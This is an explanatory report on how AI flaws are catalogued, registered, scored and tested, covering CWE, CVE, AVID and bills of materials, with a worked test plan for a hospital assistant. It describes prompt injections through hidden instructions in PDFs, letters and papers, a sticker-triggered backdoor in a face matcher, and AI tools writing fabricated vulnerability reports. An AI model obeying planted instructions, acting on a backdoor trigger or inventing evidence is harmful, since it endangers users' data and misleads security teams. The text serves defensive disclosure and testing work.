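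Suppose the makers of the email assistant check it only against CWE-1427. They put markers around every document, train the model to ignore instructions between the markers, and stop there. If an injection still gets through, the assistant can delete every message. To find that problem, they would also have to check the assistant against CWE-250, which covers excessive permissions, and CWE-1426, which covers failure to validate the model's output.

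Dividing attacks into direct and indirect can also cause testers to miss a case. They may type hostile requests into the assistant and send it hostile documents, but never try a request into which an innocent user has pasted an attacker's text. The text arrives through the user, as in a direct attack, but the attacker is a third party. Some of the defences that Narisetty and colleagues examined would trust the pasted text.

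Test results are hard to compare for a similar reason. NIST's guide treats jailbreaks as part of direct prompting, whereas Kurakin and colleagues keep them separate from prompt injection. A supplier that reports that "prompt injection" succeeds 2 per cent of the time may have left jailbreaks out. The agency should ask suppliers to describe the attacks as well as name them.

The catalogues also differ on who should fix the flaw. CWE-1427 attributes it to the product that builds the prompt, so the company that trained the model may decide that the entry doesn't concern it. RAND traces many flaws of this kind to basic properties of the model, so the company that built the assistant may wait for a better model. If each company leaves the flaw to the other, neither checks whether a hidden instruction can still make the assistant delete the user's email.

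## Registers of individual flaws, and the dispute over what belongs in them

A catalogue covers types of flaw, so the benefits agency can't use it to check whether the software it installed last year has one. It needs a register, in which each entry covers a flaw that someone has reported in a particular product. The best-known register is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which MITRE runs with backing from CISA. CVE works well for bugs in the software around a model. There is much less agreement on whether a flaw in what the model has learned should get a CVE number.

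### From a report to a CVE record

Suppose a researcher discovers that the face-matching company's server software runs code hidden in model files. Only a numbering authority can add the flaw to CVE. The CVE Program has authorised more than 400 of these organisations in 40 countries, and many are software companies that number the flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the process goes like this:

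1. The researcher contacts the authority whose remit fits the product best, which is often the supplier.
2. The authority decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability, meaning that an attacker can use it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.
3. If it is, and the flaw is public or soon will be, the authority assigns a number.
4. Once the number is public, the authority publishes a record within 72 hours.

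If a supplier refuses to assign a CVE number to a public flaw, or doesn't reply to the researcher within 72 hours, a supervising organisation makes its own decision and can tell another authority to assign one. If the flaw hasn't been published, the researcher has to go through a dispute process instead, which leaves the supplier with more control.

The record must name at least one affected product, give the type of flaw, describe it in English and link to a public account of it. It should also list the fixed versions, but a flaw can get a number before anyone has a fix. If somebody contests the record, the authority can mark it "disputed" and explain why, and some records stay disputed. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October, one suggestion was to let a mixed group make the final decision, while others preferred to show readers both sides.

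Authorities should not number flaws in products that were never publicly available. If the company built its face matcher for this agency alone, a flaw in it probably wouldn't appear in CVE. The agency would have to rely on its contract to make the company report problems.

### What the National Vulnerability Database adds

NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) takes in CVE records and adds to them. When its staff fully analyse a record, they rate the flaw's severity, choose a matching CWE number and list the affected products in a standard machine-readable form. A scanner compares that list with the programs on the agency's servers. If a record has no such list, the scanner may miss the flaw even though it has a CVE number.

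In April 2026, NVD limited which records get full analysis. A record without an NVD score may therefore describe a serious flaw that nobody at NVD has assessed, as the ChromaDB record does.

Even a complete record of a flaw may not be enough to find every affected product. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat explained that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to trace a flawed component to the products that contain it. An AI application may contain dozens of components.

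### AVID

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a project of the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, also accepts failures that have no CVE number. It has two kinds of entry. A report describes one occurrence, with evidence, while a "vulnerability" describes a recurring failure and is therefore closer to a CWE weakness.

AVID grades reports by the evidence supporting them. An "issue" is based on a handful of samples, and an "advisory" on several incidents. A "measurement" includes data and a metric, and a "detection" is a measurement that counts as critical under a threshold or statistical test.

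In March 2026, AVID relaunched with 277 new reports. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that they came from published CVEs, automated tests of language models, and failures that companies and researchers had found. AVID also narrowed its scope from all machine learning to general-purpose AI, such as language models and the tools and agents built on them. Its older entries remain, but a new flaw in the agency's face matcher would now be out of scope.

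Not all 277 reports describe newly discovered flaws. The first 58 reports in AVID's list for 2026 all repeat CVEs. At least another 51 come from running one scanner, garak, on one model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, with a separate report for each test. These reports are useful to people who run that model, but people comparing products could easily mistake them for evidence that Kimi is unusually dangerous, when the main difference may be that someone tested it.

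AVID has paused adding new vulnerabilities because the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. Majumdar wants to work with other organisations on a standard definition. In the meantime, AVID publishes the evidence without deciding whether it shows a vulnerability, which seems sensible, but readers have to work out which of several hundred reports describe the same problem.

### NVIDIA's argument

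NVIDIA argues that models themselves should rarely get CVE numbers. It applies two tests:

1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that a number would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA answers no to both questions for nearly all attacks on models. A face matcher that accepts an altered selfie is performing the calculation it learned in training. Other face matchers accept altered selfies too, so giving this one its own number would mostly repeat what the catalogues already cover.

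NVIDIA compares this to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time through yes-or-no questions. The database answers correctly, and the website gets the CVE number because it passes on the attacker's questions without checking them. In NVIDIA's view, a model is like the database, and the application around it should control who can send queries and watch for hostile ones.

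The argument has practical merit, because security teams respond to a CVE number by looking for an update, and a record that a language model "can be jailbroken" gives them nothing to install. It also isn't obviously self-serving, since NVIDIA makes frameworks as well as models, and under its approach its own products receive CVE numbers, as NeMo did.

But the comparison with SQL injection is incomplete, because a website's developer can guard against SQL injection with parameterised queries, while the developer of a face-matching website has no equivalent way to clean a selfie. Telling that developer to "detect adversarial queries" assigns the job to someone who may not be able to do it.

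### The case for recording flaws in models

NVIDIA's first test depends on what counts as a model's intended function. If the function is to apply its weights correctly, a model almost never fails. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) instead defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. The face matcher fails by that standard, because its developer meant it to tell people apart.

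The paper proposes a register called Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE, with its own process for telling developers about flaws before telling the public. Keeping it separate would avoid stretching CVE's definition of a vulnerability. However, its scope of "any unexpected behaviour" is very broad. A chatbot that gets a film's release date wrong could qualify, and a security team would have to sort such errors from the flaws an attacker can use.

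NVIDIA's second test treats a flaw that all models share as equally bad in all of them. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon resisted injections far better than Kimi K3. A company choosing between two models for an email assistant would want to know that. An AVID measurement could express this difference, which a CVE number couldn't do well.

A lasting record would also help with the partly patchable flaws that Alhajjar and colleagues describe, because an owner could see that a new release still has the same problem.

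CVE's rules don't settle the dispute, but they do bar a numbering authority from refusing a CVE number solely because the product uses machine learning. A flaw can also qualify without a fix, although NVIDIA describes CVEs as tracking "discrete, fixable weaknesses".

### What the CVE Program has advised

The CVE Program's AI working group dates from August 2024, according to Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*. The group ran a survey on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers, and the CVE Program (2025) called the results "surprisingly mixed".

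The CVE Program's minutes for 8 January 2025 show that its Board supported putting the group's recommendations in a blog post, to get feedback from the community before issuing formal guidance. The post came out on 18 February, according to the minutes for the following day. The working group on AI weaknesses in CWE had commented on it, since the two groups have to agree on where a weakness ends and a vulnerability begins. A blog post can influence numbering authorities, but it doesn't bind them as the rules do.

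According to Keller, who works for the security company Zafran, one of the group's early conclusions is that a prompt injection can get a CVE number if it leads to a conventional security failure, such as exposing personal data, but generally shouldn't if it only gets past a detector. This is consistent with the programme's 2024 rules, under which evading a detector usually doesn't count as a vulnerability. The rules make an exception when a product explicitly claims to detect something and fails, which probably explains why PickleScan, one of Hugging Face's scanners for model files, has CVE numbers for ways of evading it.

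By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, covering problems such as unsafe model loading and prompt injection. The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications rather than in models, which is close to NVIDIA's position. The Board also discussed the need for precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit, so the basic terms were still unclear eight months after the blog post.

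### A backdoored model

Suppose the agency's face matcher came from a public model hub, and someone discovers that it accepts anybody with a yellow sticker on his glasses. The result under NVIDIA's tests is now different, because the model fails at its function by letting impostors through, and the backdoor is specific to this set of weights. A CVE record could identify the file so that users could replace it. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may warrant a CVE number, and the CVE rules allow one for products that someone has modified to be malicious.

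NVIDIA limits the exception to deliberate poisoning, but that limit is hard to apply. An investigator might find the sticker photographs in the training data without learning whether an attacker or a careless contractor put them there. In either case, every impostor with a sticker gets in, and the agency needs the same warning.

Copies of a model also complicate record-keeping. Under the CVE rules, products that share the same vulnerable code share one number, so treating weights like code would give the original model and its fine-tuned copies a single record. Someone would still have to find those copies. A version with rounded weights has a different hash and may have a different name. Further training may also have weakened the backdoor in some copies but not others, so the record would have to list each copy as "affected", "unaffected" or "unknown". Often, only "unknown" would be accurate.

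### A prompt injection

If an email assistant deletes a user's messages because of instructions hidden in a PDF, NVIDIA would give the CVE number to the assistant, because it let the model delete email without asking the user. CVE already works this way in similar cases. GPT Academic, an open-source tool for researchers, has CVE-2024-10954 for a prompt injection that leads to code execution. The coding tool Cursor has CVE-2025-32018 because instructions in a malicious document could make its agent write files.

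One CVE rule, written for software in general, helps when several products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. Each vulnerable product gets its own number if there is a secure way to use that functionality; otherwise, they all share one.

The email assistant's developer could have required the user's approval before any deletion. That is a secure way to use the model, at least against this attack, so the rule supports assigning a number to the assistant but not to the model.

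An assistant that reviews research papers is a harder case, because no permission setting stops text hidden in a paper from producing a favourable review. Because there is no secure way to use the model, the same rule would place the fault in the model or in language models generally. As NVIDIA says, a single identifier for all language models would be useless to a buyer. A record of how often such attacks succeed against a particular model would help, and AVID is better suited to hold it.

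For now, the best approach is probably to use CVE for flaws in applications and frameworks and for specific backdoored weights, and reports that measure the tendencies all models share to different degrees. This approach would still depend on people reporting the flaws.

### What is in CVE so far

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) examined about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. His system of AI agents classified each record as unrelated to AI, an ordinary flaw in the AI supply chain, or "adversarial AI", which means an attack of a kind in NIST's guide. One part of the system classified the records and another criticised the classifications.

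| Category | Share of CVEs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related | 1.57% | 2,010 |

About two-thirds of the AI-related records therefore describe conventional flaws. This fits NVIDIA's account of how people use CVE, but it doesn't show that conventional flaws are more common in AI systems, because numbering authorities may turn away flaws in models and so keep them out of the data. Maugeri also found that some of the attacks in NIST's guide hardly appear in the records, and called for more research on them and more detailed records.

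Even a low rate of classification errors could distort the counts, because nearly all CVEs have nothing to do with AI. Wrongly labelling 0.5 per cent of the unrelated records as AI-related would add about 630 false entries, almost as many as the whole adversarial group. The rise in adversarial records from 2024 could also partly reflect new vocabulary, since a record that mentions "prompt injection" is easier to recognise than an older one that describes the same attack in other words.

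The definition of an "AI vulnerability" affects the count even more, so reported growth means little unless readers know what was counted. The security company Wallarm reported more than 400 AI-related vulnerabilities in 2024. Fluency Security objects in *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* that Wallarm included almost any flaw connected with a programming interface, whether or not it involved a model.

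### What vendors agree to hear about

Researchers usually report a flaw to the vendor first. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the public disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They searched bug bounty platforms, vendors' websites and the standard files where websites list security contacts. They found no public reporting channel at 36 per cent of the vendors, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

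Two researchers independently classified a sample of the passages about AI and agreed closely. The table lists some of the flaws that vendors' policies mentioned and shows how often the policies accepted or excluded each one.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
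| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up statements) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but vendors don't treat every flaw in a model as an unavoidable property. Most of those that mention model extraction want reports of it, probably to protect their own intellectual property. But accepting a report commits a vendor to much less than publishing a CVE does, and the vendor may respond by changing the application.

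Eight vendors justified excluding flaws by citing a lack of demonstrated impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five objected that researchers couldn't reproduce the result reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Google's first point is reasonable if the jailbreak only gets a chatbot to write a rude poem, but weaker if it helps the user attack other people.

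Of the 33 bug bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws and four paid less. These policies don't show a general reluctance to take AI flaws seriously. The larger problem is that 44 per cent of vendors, according to Piao and colleagues, had a reporting channel but didn't mention AI, so a researcher who finds a poisoned model can't tell whether the vendor will accept a report about it.

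The researchers also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these vendors. Most of the incidents concerned harmful or misleading content, while vendors and academics concentrated on technical attacks. Registers that depend on vendors' security teams will therefore tend to miss many of the failures the public complains about. Some of those failures involved no attack, so they belong in a register of safety incidents instead.

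### Scoring a flaw that works only sometimes

Most public severity scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, when the harm stays within the vulnerable component, the basic formula is

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10

and the result is rounded up to one decimal place. If there is no impact, the score is 0. *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four values depend on how the attacker reaches the product, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a user has to do something.

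The email assistant shows how this works. An attacker can reach it over the network (0.85) without any privileges (0.85), but the user has to open the PDF with it (0.62). Deleting every message does serious damage to integrity and availability. If the attack is simple (0.77), then

impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.18

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

and the score is 8.1.

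The formula has no input for how often the injection works. The closest input is complexity, and an assessor could argue that a model's randomness makes the attack complex, which lowers that value to 0.44 and the score to 6.8. But complexity can only be rated low or high, so an injection that works nine times in ten can get the same score as one that works once in a hundred.

Adding a success rate to the formula wouldn't fully solve this, because the rate depends on how many times the attacker can try. An attacker who can email the same victim every day is much more likely to succeed than one who can try only once.

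Conventional flaws can be unreliable too, for example when an attack needs two events to happen in exactly the right order, but a patch can usually remove them, unlike flaws in a model. If retraining cuts an injection's success rate from 30 to 2 per cent, the CVE record must still list the new version as either "affected" or "unaffected", and the owner can't tell from either label what changed.

Microsoft (2023) has a separate severity scheme for AI flaws, which rates attacks such as membership inference by the confidence or accuracy the attacker achieves. This suits models better than a yes-or-no rating, provided the assessor doesn't rely on average accuracy. OWASP's draft *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System* keeps CVSS's values for complexity, privileges and user interaction, and adds metrics specific to AI. An owner should still ask for the test results behind any single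 score.

### False and low-quality records

A CVE number doesn't prove that a flaw exists. The security company JFrog found that 54 of 55 CVEs from one source were invented. CVE rules require a numbering authority to have reasonable evidence and a public reference, but a convincing fake advisory can serve as the reference. If the authority doesn't test the claim, the invented flaw gets a number, and scanners may report it to everyone who uses the product.

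The volume of records makes careful checking harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that security engineer Jerry Gamblin forecast 70,135 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. Gamblin later told the CVE Program's July forum that the growth was no reason to panic, since it partly reflects better reporting and few of the flaws need urgent action.

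Others at the forum were under more strain. Some said they received ten times as many reports as before, because AI tools make it easy to find possible flaws and write them up. Speakers described reports with fabricated evidence, exaggerated severity, and references to files and functions that didn't exist. Several participants found that obviously bad reports were disappearing and that wrong reports now looked professional, so they take more work to reject. These accounts come from people who chose to attend a forum on the subject, so they may overstate how widespread the problem is. Many participants also found AI useful for reproducing flaws and drafting records.

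One simple check is whether the files and functions named in a report exist. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, are developing a tool called MINT to do this before a person spends time on the report. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that language models may rate severity better when they assess each part of a CVSS score against set criteria than when they produce a number directly.

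The CVE Program also has a six-month trial in which leading AI companies can assign numbers to flaws they discover. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence, human validation and a check for duplicates. Participants can't number flaws in a product whose supplier is a numbering authority. These conditions address false reports well, but the trial does little to settle which flaws in models should get numbers.

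People who report flaws in models also have to repeat a lot of paperwork. A researcher who finds an injection may have to describe it separately to the model's developer, the company behind the application, and AVID. With a single reporting form, such as FLARE-AI's, the researcher could send all of them the same evidence. AVID also offers software agents that turn a web page into a draft report, because almost all its early contributors struggled with the long form. The agents should bring in more reports, but their drafts will repeat any errors in the web pages.

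## Checking one system against the inventories

Registers and catalogues help only an owner who knows what the system contains. Suppose a large hospital group builds an assistant for its doctors. Its engineers download a language model with 8 billion weights from Hugging Face, fine-tune it on 40,000 patient notes, and connect it to a search over guidelines, patient records and referral letters. When a doctor asks a question, the software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer or drafts a letter. Staff send it 100,000 queries a day.

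### Listing the parts

A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components. For ordinary software, it lists programs, libraries and their versions. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out what it should contain. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what to add for AI, including models, datasets and the flow of data between components. The hospital's bill of materials might look like this.

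| Part | What the hospital records |
|---|---|
| Base model | publisher, exact version, hash of every file, licence, known training data |
| Fine-tuned model | the base model it came from, training date and settings, hash of the file on the server |
| Patient notes used in training | source, dates, sensitivity, hash of the dataset |
| Document search | ChromaDB 1.5.9 with its Python server, the embedding model, who can add documents |
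| Software that runs the model | Ollama 0.17.0 and the libraries it needs |
| Hardware | NVIDIA RTX A6000 cards |
| Outside services | the login service, and what data it receives |

The engineers rounded the weights after fine-tuning so that the model would fit on cheaper cards. The publisher's signature doesn't cover the resulting file, so the hospital has to hash and sign it. The engineers should also run their tests on the rounded version, because rounding can change how a model behaves.

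The G7 group considered adding a system's level of autonomy to the list but decided against it, partly because countries may handle the subject differently. The hospital should record its system's level of autonomy anyway, because an assistant that can only draft letters is much less dangerous than one that can send them.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

Scanners can read a bill of materials if it is in a standard format. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Version 1.7 of CycloneDX became an international standard in December 2025 (Ecma International, *Standard ECMA-424*, 2025). CycloneDX covers services and vulnerabilities as well as models, so the hospital can describe the whole system in one file.

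Many models have no version number, so OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* identifies a Hugging Face model by its commit hash, which points to one saved state of the repository. If the repository contains several rounded versions of the model, each file can have its own entry. The entry for a fine-tuned model lists its base model as an "ancestor". In the guide's example, the ancestor is a Llama model with no commit hash, so a reader can't tell which files the developer started from. The hospital should include the base model's commit hash.

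The guide allows the hospital to describe a dataset inside the model's entry, which it suggests for private healthcare data, or to give the dataset its own entry and link to it. A separate entry is probably better here, because the hospital may train several models on the same notes and would want to find all of those models if a patient's record turned out to be wrong.

The example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* also has fields for technical limitations and for performance figures with confidence intervals. The hospital could use these fields to keep its test results with the model version it tested.

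SPDX divides its format into profiles by subject. The AI profile's own rules, set out in SPDX's *AI*, require only two licence entries for each AI package: the licence its publisher declares and the one the bill's author concludes is correct. A file can therefore conform without naming any training data. The profile also has an optional risk rating, but SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* warns that the rating's categories come from EU product-safety rules and differ from those in the EU AI Act. A rating of "high" doesn't mean the Act treats a system as high-risk.

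*What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a coming version with a new profile for services and updated profiles for AI and datasets. SPDX released a candidate for testing in January but had listed no final version in its *News & Announcements* by mid-October. The hospital could use either format, though for now CycloneDX seems easier for a system with several services.

### What public models leave out

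The hospital can describe its own parts fully, but it depends on the publisher for information about the base model. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads.

| Information | Share of bills that include it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
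| Link to a version-controlled repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

The bills averaged 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 68.7. Even these scores overstate how complete the bills are, because every bill got 20 points for fields such as its format and serial number, which contain no information about the model for a buyer to use.

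Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, and it seems unlikely that none of their publishers had written one. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. The engineers should therefore read the publisher's page before deciding that something is missing.

Publishers named datasets for 64.93 per cent of the models with a research paper and 35.35 per cent of the rest. But a publisher that names one dataset may not have named them all. If the hospital can't find out what the base model learned from, it should write "unknown" in the bill and count a possible backdoor as an open risk.

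### Matching the list against known flaws

The engineers next compare the bill with CVE and the other registers. Two of the programs have flaws described earlier. Ollama 0.17.0 can leak the server's memory, and updating to 0.17.1 fixes that. ChromaDB 1.5.9 can let a stranger run code on the server, and the registers list no fix, so the engineers switch to its Rust server, which doesn't have the flaw. They have to record which server they use in the bill, because a scanner that reads only "ChromaDB 1.5.9" will keep reporting the flaw.

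The security profile in SPDX has four statuses for a flaw: affected, not affected, under investigation and fixed. After the switch, the hospital can mark the ChromaDB flaw "not affected" and give the reason, so the next engineer doesn't have to investigate it again.

A search by CVE number would miss GPUThor, the memory attack on the A6000 cards, because it has no CVE number. Someone also has to read NVIDIA's security notices. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns more generally that a bill of materials improves security only when owners connect it to scanners and security advisories.

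The engineers can search AVID for reports about the model itself. They should look up the base model as well as their own version, because nobody outside the hospital has heard of their version. Majumdar plans a new release of AVID every one or two weeks, so a search soon goes out of date. If AVID has no reports about the base model, it may be only because nobody has submitted any.

### Choosing tests for flaws nobody has reported

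The engineers then go through the bill part by part and use the catalogues to identify what could go wrong with each. For the document search, CWE lists prompt injection and missing permission checks. For the patient notes, they need NIST's guide, because CWE's view for AI has no entry for membership inference or poisoned data.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, including cases with no attacker. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026. It also reports that nearly every entry has a title, description and date, but that contributors often leave out optional labels such as the affected sector. Filtering by sector would miss many cases, so the engineers should search the text for words like "hospital" and "diagnosis".

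The most worrying entry in the hospital's bill of materials is the list of people who can add documents. Referral letters come from outside the hospital, so anyone who can get a letter into the system can give the model text to read.

| Flaw | Test | Measure | Protection | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known software flaws | match the bill against registers and vendors' notices | open matches, and days until each is fixed | updates, or isolating the affected server | flaws nobody has recorded |
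| Altered or malicious model file | check signatures and hashes, and scan files before loading | files that fail | file formats without code; signing the hospital's own version | a flaw in the loader; a bad model with a valid signature |
| Instructions hidden in documents (CWE-1427) | plant them in test letters and let the attacker adapt | share of scenarios in which the attack succeeds within a set number of attempts | rules outside the model that limit its actions | misleading summaries |
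| Access to the wrong records (CWE-862) | log in as staff from one ward and ask about patients on another | records shown without permission | searching only documents the user may open | staff who misuse their own access |
| Unsafe output (CWE-1426) | get the model to write scripts and links to outside addresses | outputs that run code or send data | displaying answers as plain text | wrong medical statements |
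| Memorised patient notes | give the model the start of a note; run membership inference | notes completed; members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate | removing names; differential privacy | patients with many notes |
| Backdoor in the base model | check its origin, try likely triggers, examine the weights | no reliable one exists | limits on what the assistant can do | a trigger nobody tries |
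| Theft of the fine-tuned weights | try to reach them from ordinary staff accounts | accounts that can decrypt them | encryption, and access according to role | insiders; weights in memory |

The hospital has to prepare for the memorisation tests before it fine-tunes the model. It should keep a random selection of notes out of the training data, so that the notes used for training and those held back differ only by chance. It can also add notes about invented patients to the training data and later check whether the model repeats their details. If it uses differential privacy, it should count all of a patient's notes as one record.

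Encrypting the base model's weights would be pointless because anyone can download them. The fine-tuned weights need protection because they may contain traces of patient notes. RAND's controls for model weights also include regular hash checks and a central inventory of the models in use, which would help the hospital notice an old version still running on a forgotten server.

### What automated tools can do

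Two widely used open-source tools can run some of these tests. garak, which NVIDIA maintains, sends a model many known attack prompts, including jailbreaks and injections, more than once each. Its detectors score the answers, and it reports a failure rate for each kind of attack. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a framework for building tests. The engineers supply the tasks, the tools the model may use and a way of scoring the results, and Inspect runs the tests and logs every step. Inspect suits the test with planted referral letters because that test needs the whole assistant, not just the model. AVID's software can turn results from either tool into reports.

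The engineers can't use either tool to find out whether a doctor on one ward should be able to see a certain patient's record, so they have to write that test from the hospital's own access rules.

Results also vary from one run to the next. If the true failure rate is 10 per cent and a tool makes 100 independent attempts, the number of failures will usually be between 4 and 16. A fall from 10 failures to 5 after an update is therefore weak evidence of improvement. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall from 10 to 5 per cent, the engineers would need roughly 430 attempts before the update and 430 after.

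Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed with their adaptive attackers that the choice of attacks can affect a test's results far more than chance does. A tool that runs the same prompts every month can give very consistent results and still miss flaws that a determined attacker would find. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend combining adversarial prompts with large-scale tests of a model's behaviour.

### What a clean result means

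Suppose the testers take 300 queries at random from ordinary use, and none of the answers reveals a record that the user may not see. If each query has an independent probability *p* of failing, the chance of 300 passes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1 per cent. At 100,000 queries a day, the clean test is therefore compatible with about 1,000 failures daily. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that. For *n* clean trials the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so getting it down to ten failures a day would take 30,000 trials.

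Even a bound of 1 per cent is too low if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the testers chose only 30 queries and ran each one ten times. If each query either always fails or never fails, the repeats add nothing, and the bound rises to 9.5 per cent, as for 30 trials, or 9,500 failures a day. The original bound also rises, to about 1.7 per cent, if the detector catches only 60 per cent of real failures.

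If the engineers fix a failure, they also can't rerun the same 300 queries and claim the same bound. They have adjusted the system to those queries, so they need a new random selection.

None of these bounds applies to an attacker who adapts, because such an attacker doesn't choose queries at random and can keep reusing one that works. A stronger attacker can also succeed where weaker ones fail, as Kurakin and colleagues found with Gemini 4 Argon. The hospital should report its results against random queries and against adaptive attackers separately, and say how many attempts the attackers had.

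### Recording a flaw that has no fix

Suppose hidden instructions in referral letters succeed in 6 of 300 scenarios, with up to ten attempts in each. The engineers can't patch the model, so they stop the assistant from opening outside links and require a doctor to approve every letter. The flaw remains, so hidden instructions could still make a summary leave out an allergy.

The hospital's record should describe the attack, the exact version tested, the result and the protections in place. A result of 6 out of 300 is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. If the hospital only marked the flaw "affected" and closed the case, the record would omit these details.

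The record also needs a named owner with the authority to switch off the feature. This might be the doctor in charge of the referral service, with an engineer responsible for the tests. The model's publisher would be a poor choice because it doesn't control which letters the assistant reads. The owner decides whether the hospital can accept the remaining risk. That decision should expire, perhaps after three months, so that somebody has to make it again.

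The engineers should retest sooner if they change the weights, the rounding, the prompt's instructions, the document sources or the assistant's permissions, or if someone publishes a better attack. The owner can agree beforehand on what result would require switching the feature off. In a retest under the same conditions, chance could easily explain a rise to 9 successes out of 300, but a rise to 18 would be hard to explain that way. If that happens, the assistant should stop reading outside letters until the engineers find the cause.

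### What the EU AI Act requires

If the hospital is in the European Union, some of these checks may be compulsory. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't set a threshold, such as a maximum success rate for injections, so the hospital would have to justify its own.

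An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. An assistant that decides which emergency patients doctors see first would fall under the listed uses. One that helps diagnose patients may count as a medical device, while one that only finds guidelines and drafts letters may fall outside both groups. A hospital that develops a high-risk system and puts it into service under its own name has the duties of a provider, including those in Article 15.

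Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk and has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must test these models, including with adversarial attacks. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The bill of materials can supply some of the evidence for these duties. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that following the voluntary G7 guidance could help organisations meet at least some of the Act's obligations.

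The hospital's base model is probably too small to fall under Article 55. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. By the usual estimate of six calculations per weight for each token, training 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ calculations, a fourteenth of the threshold. The hospital therefore can't assume that the law required the publisher to test the model before releasing it.
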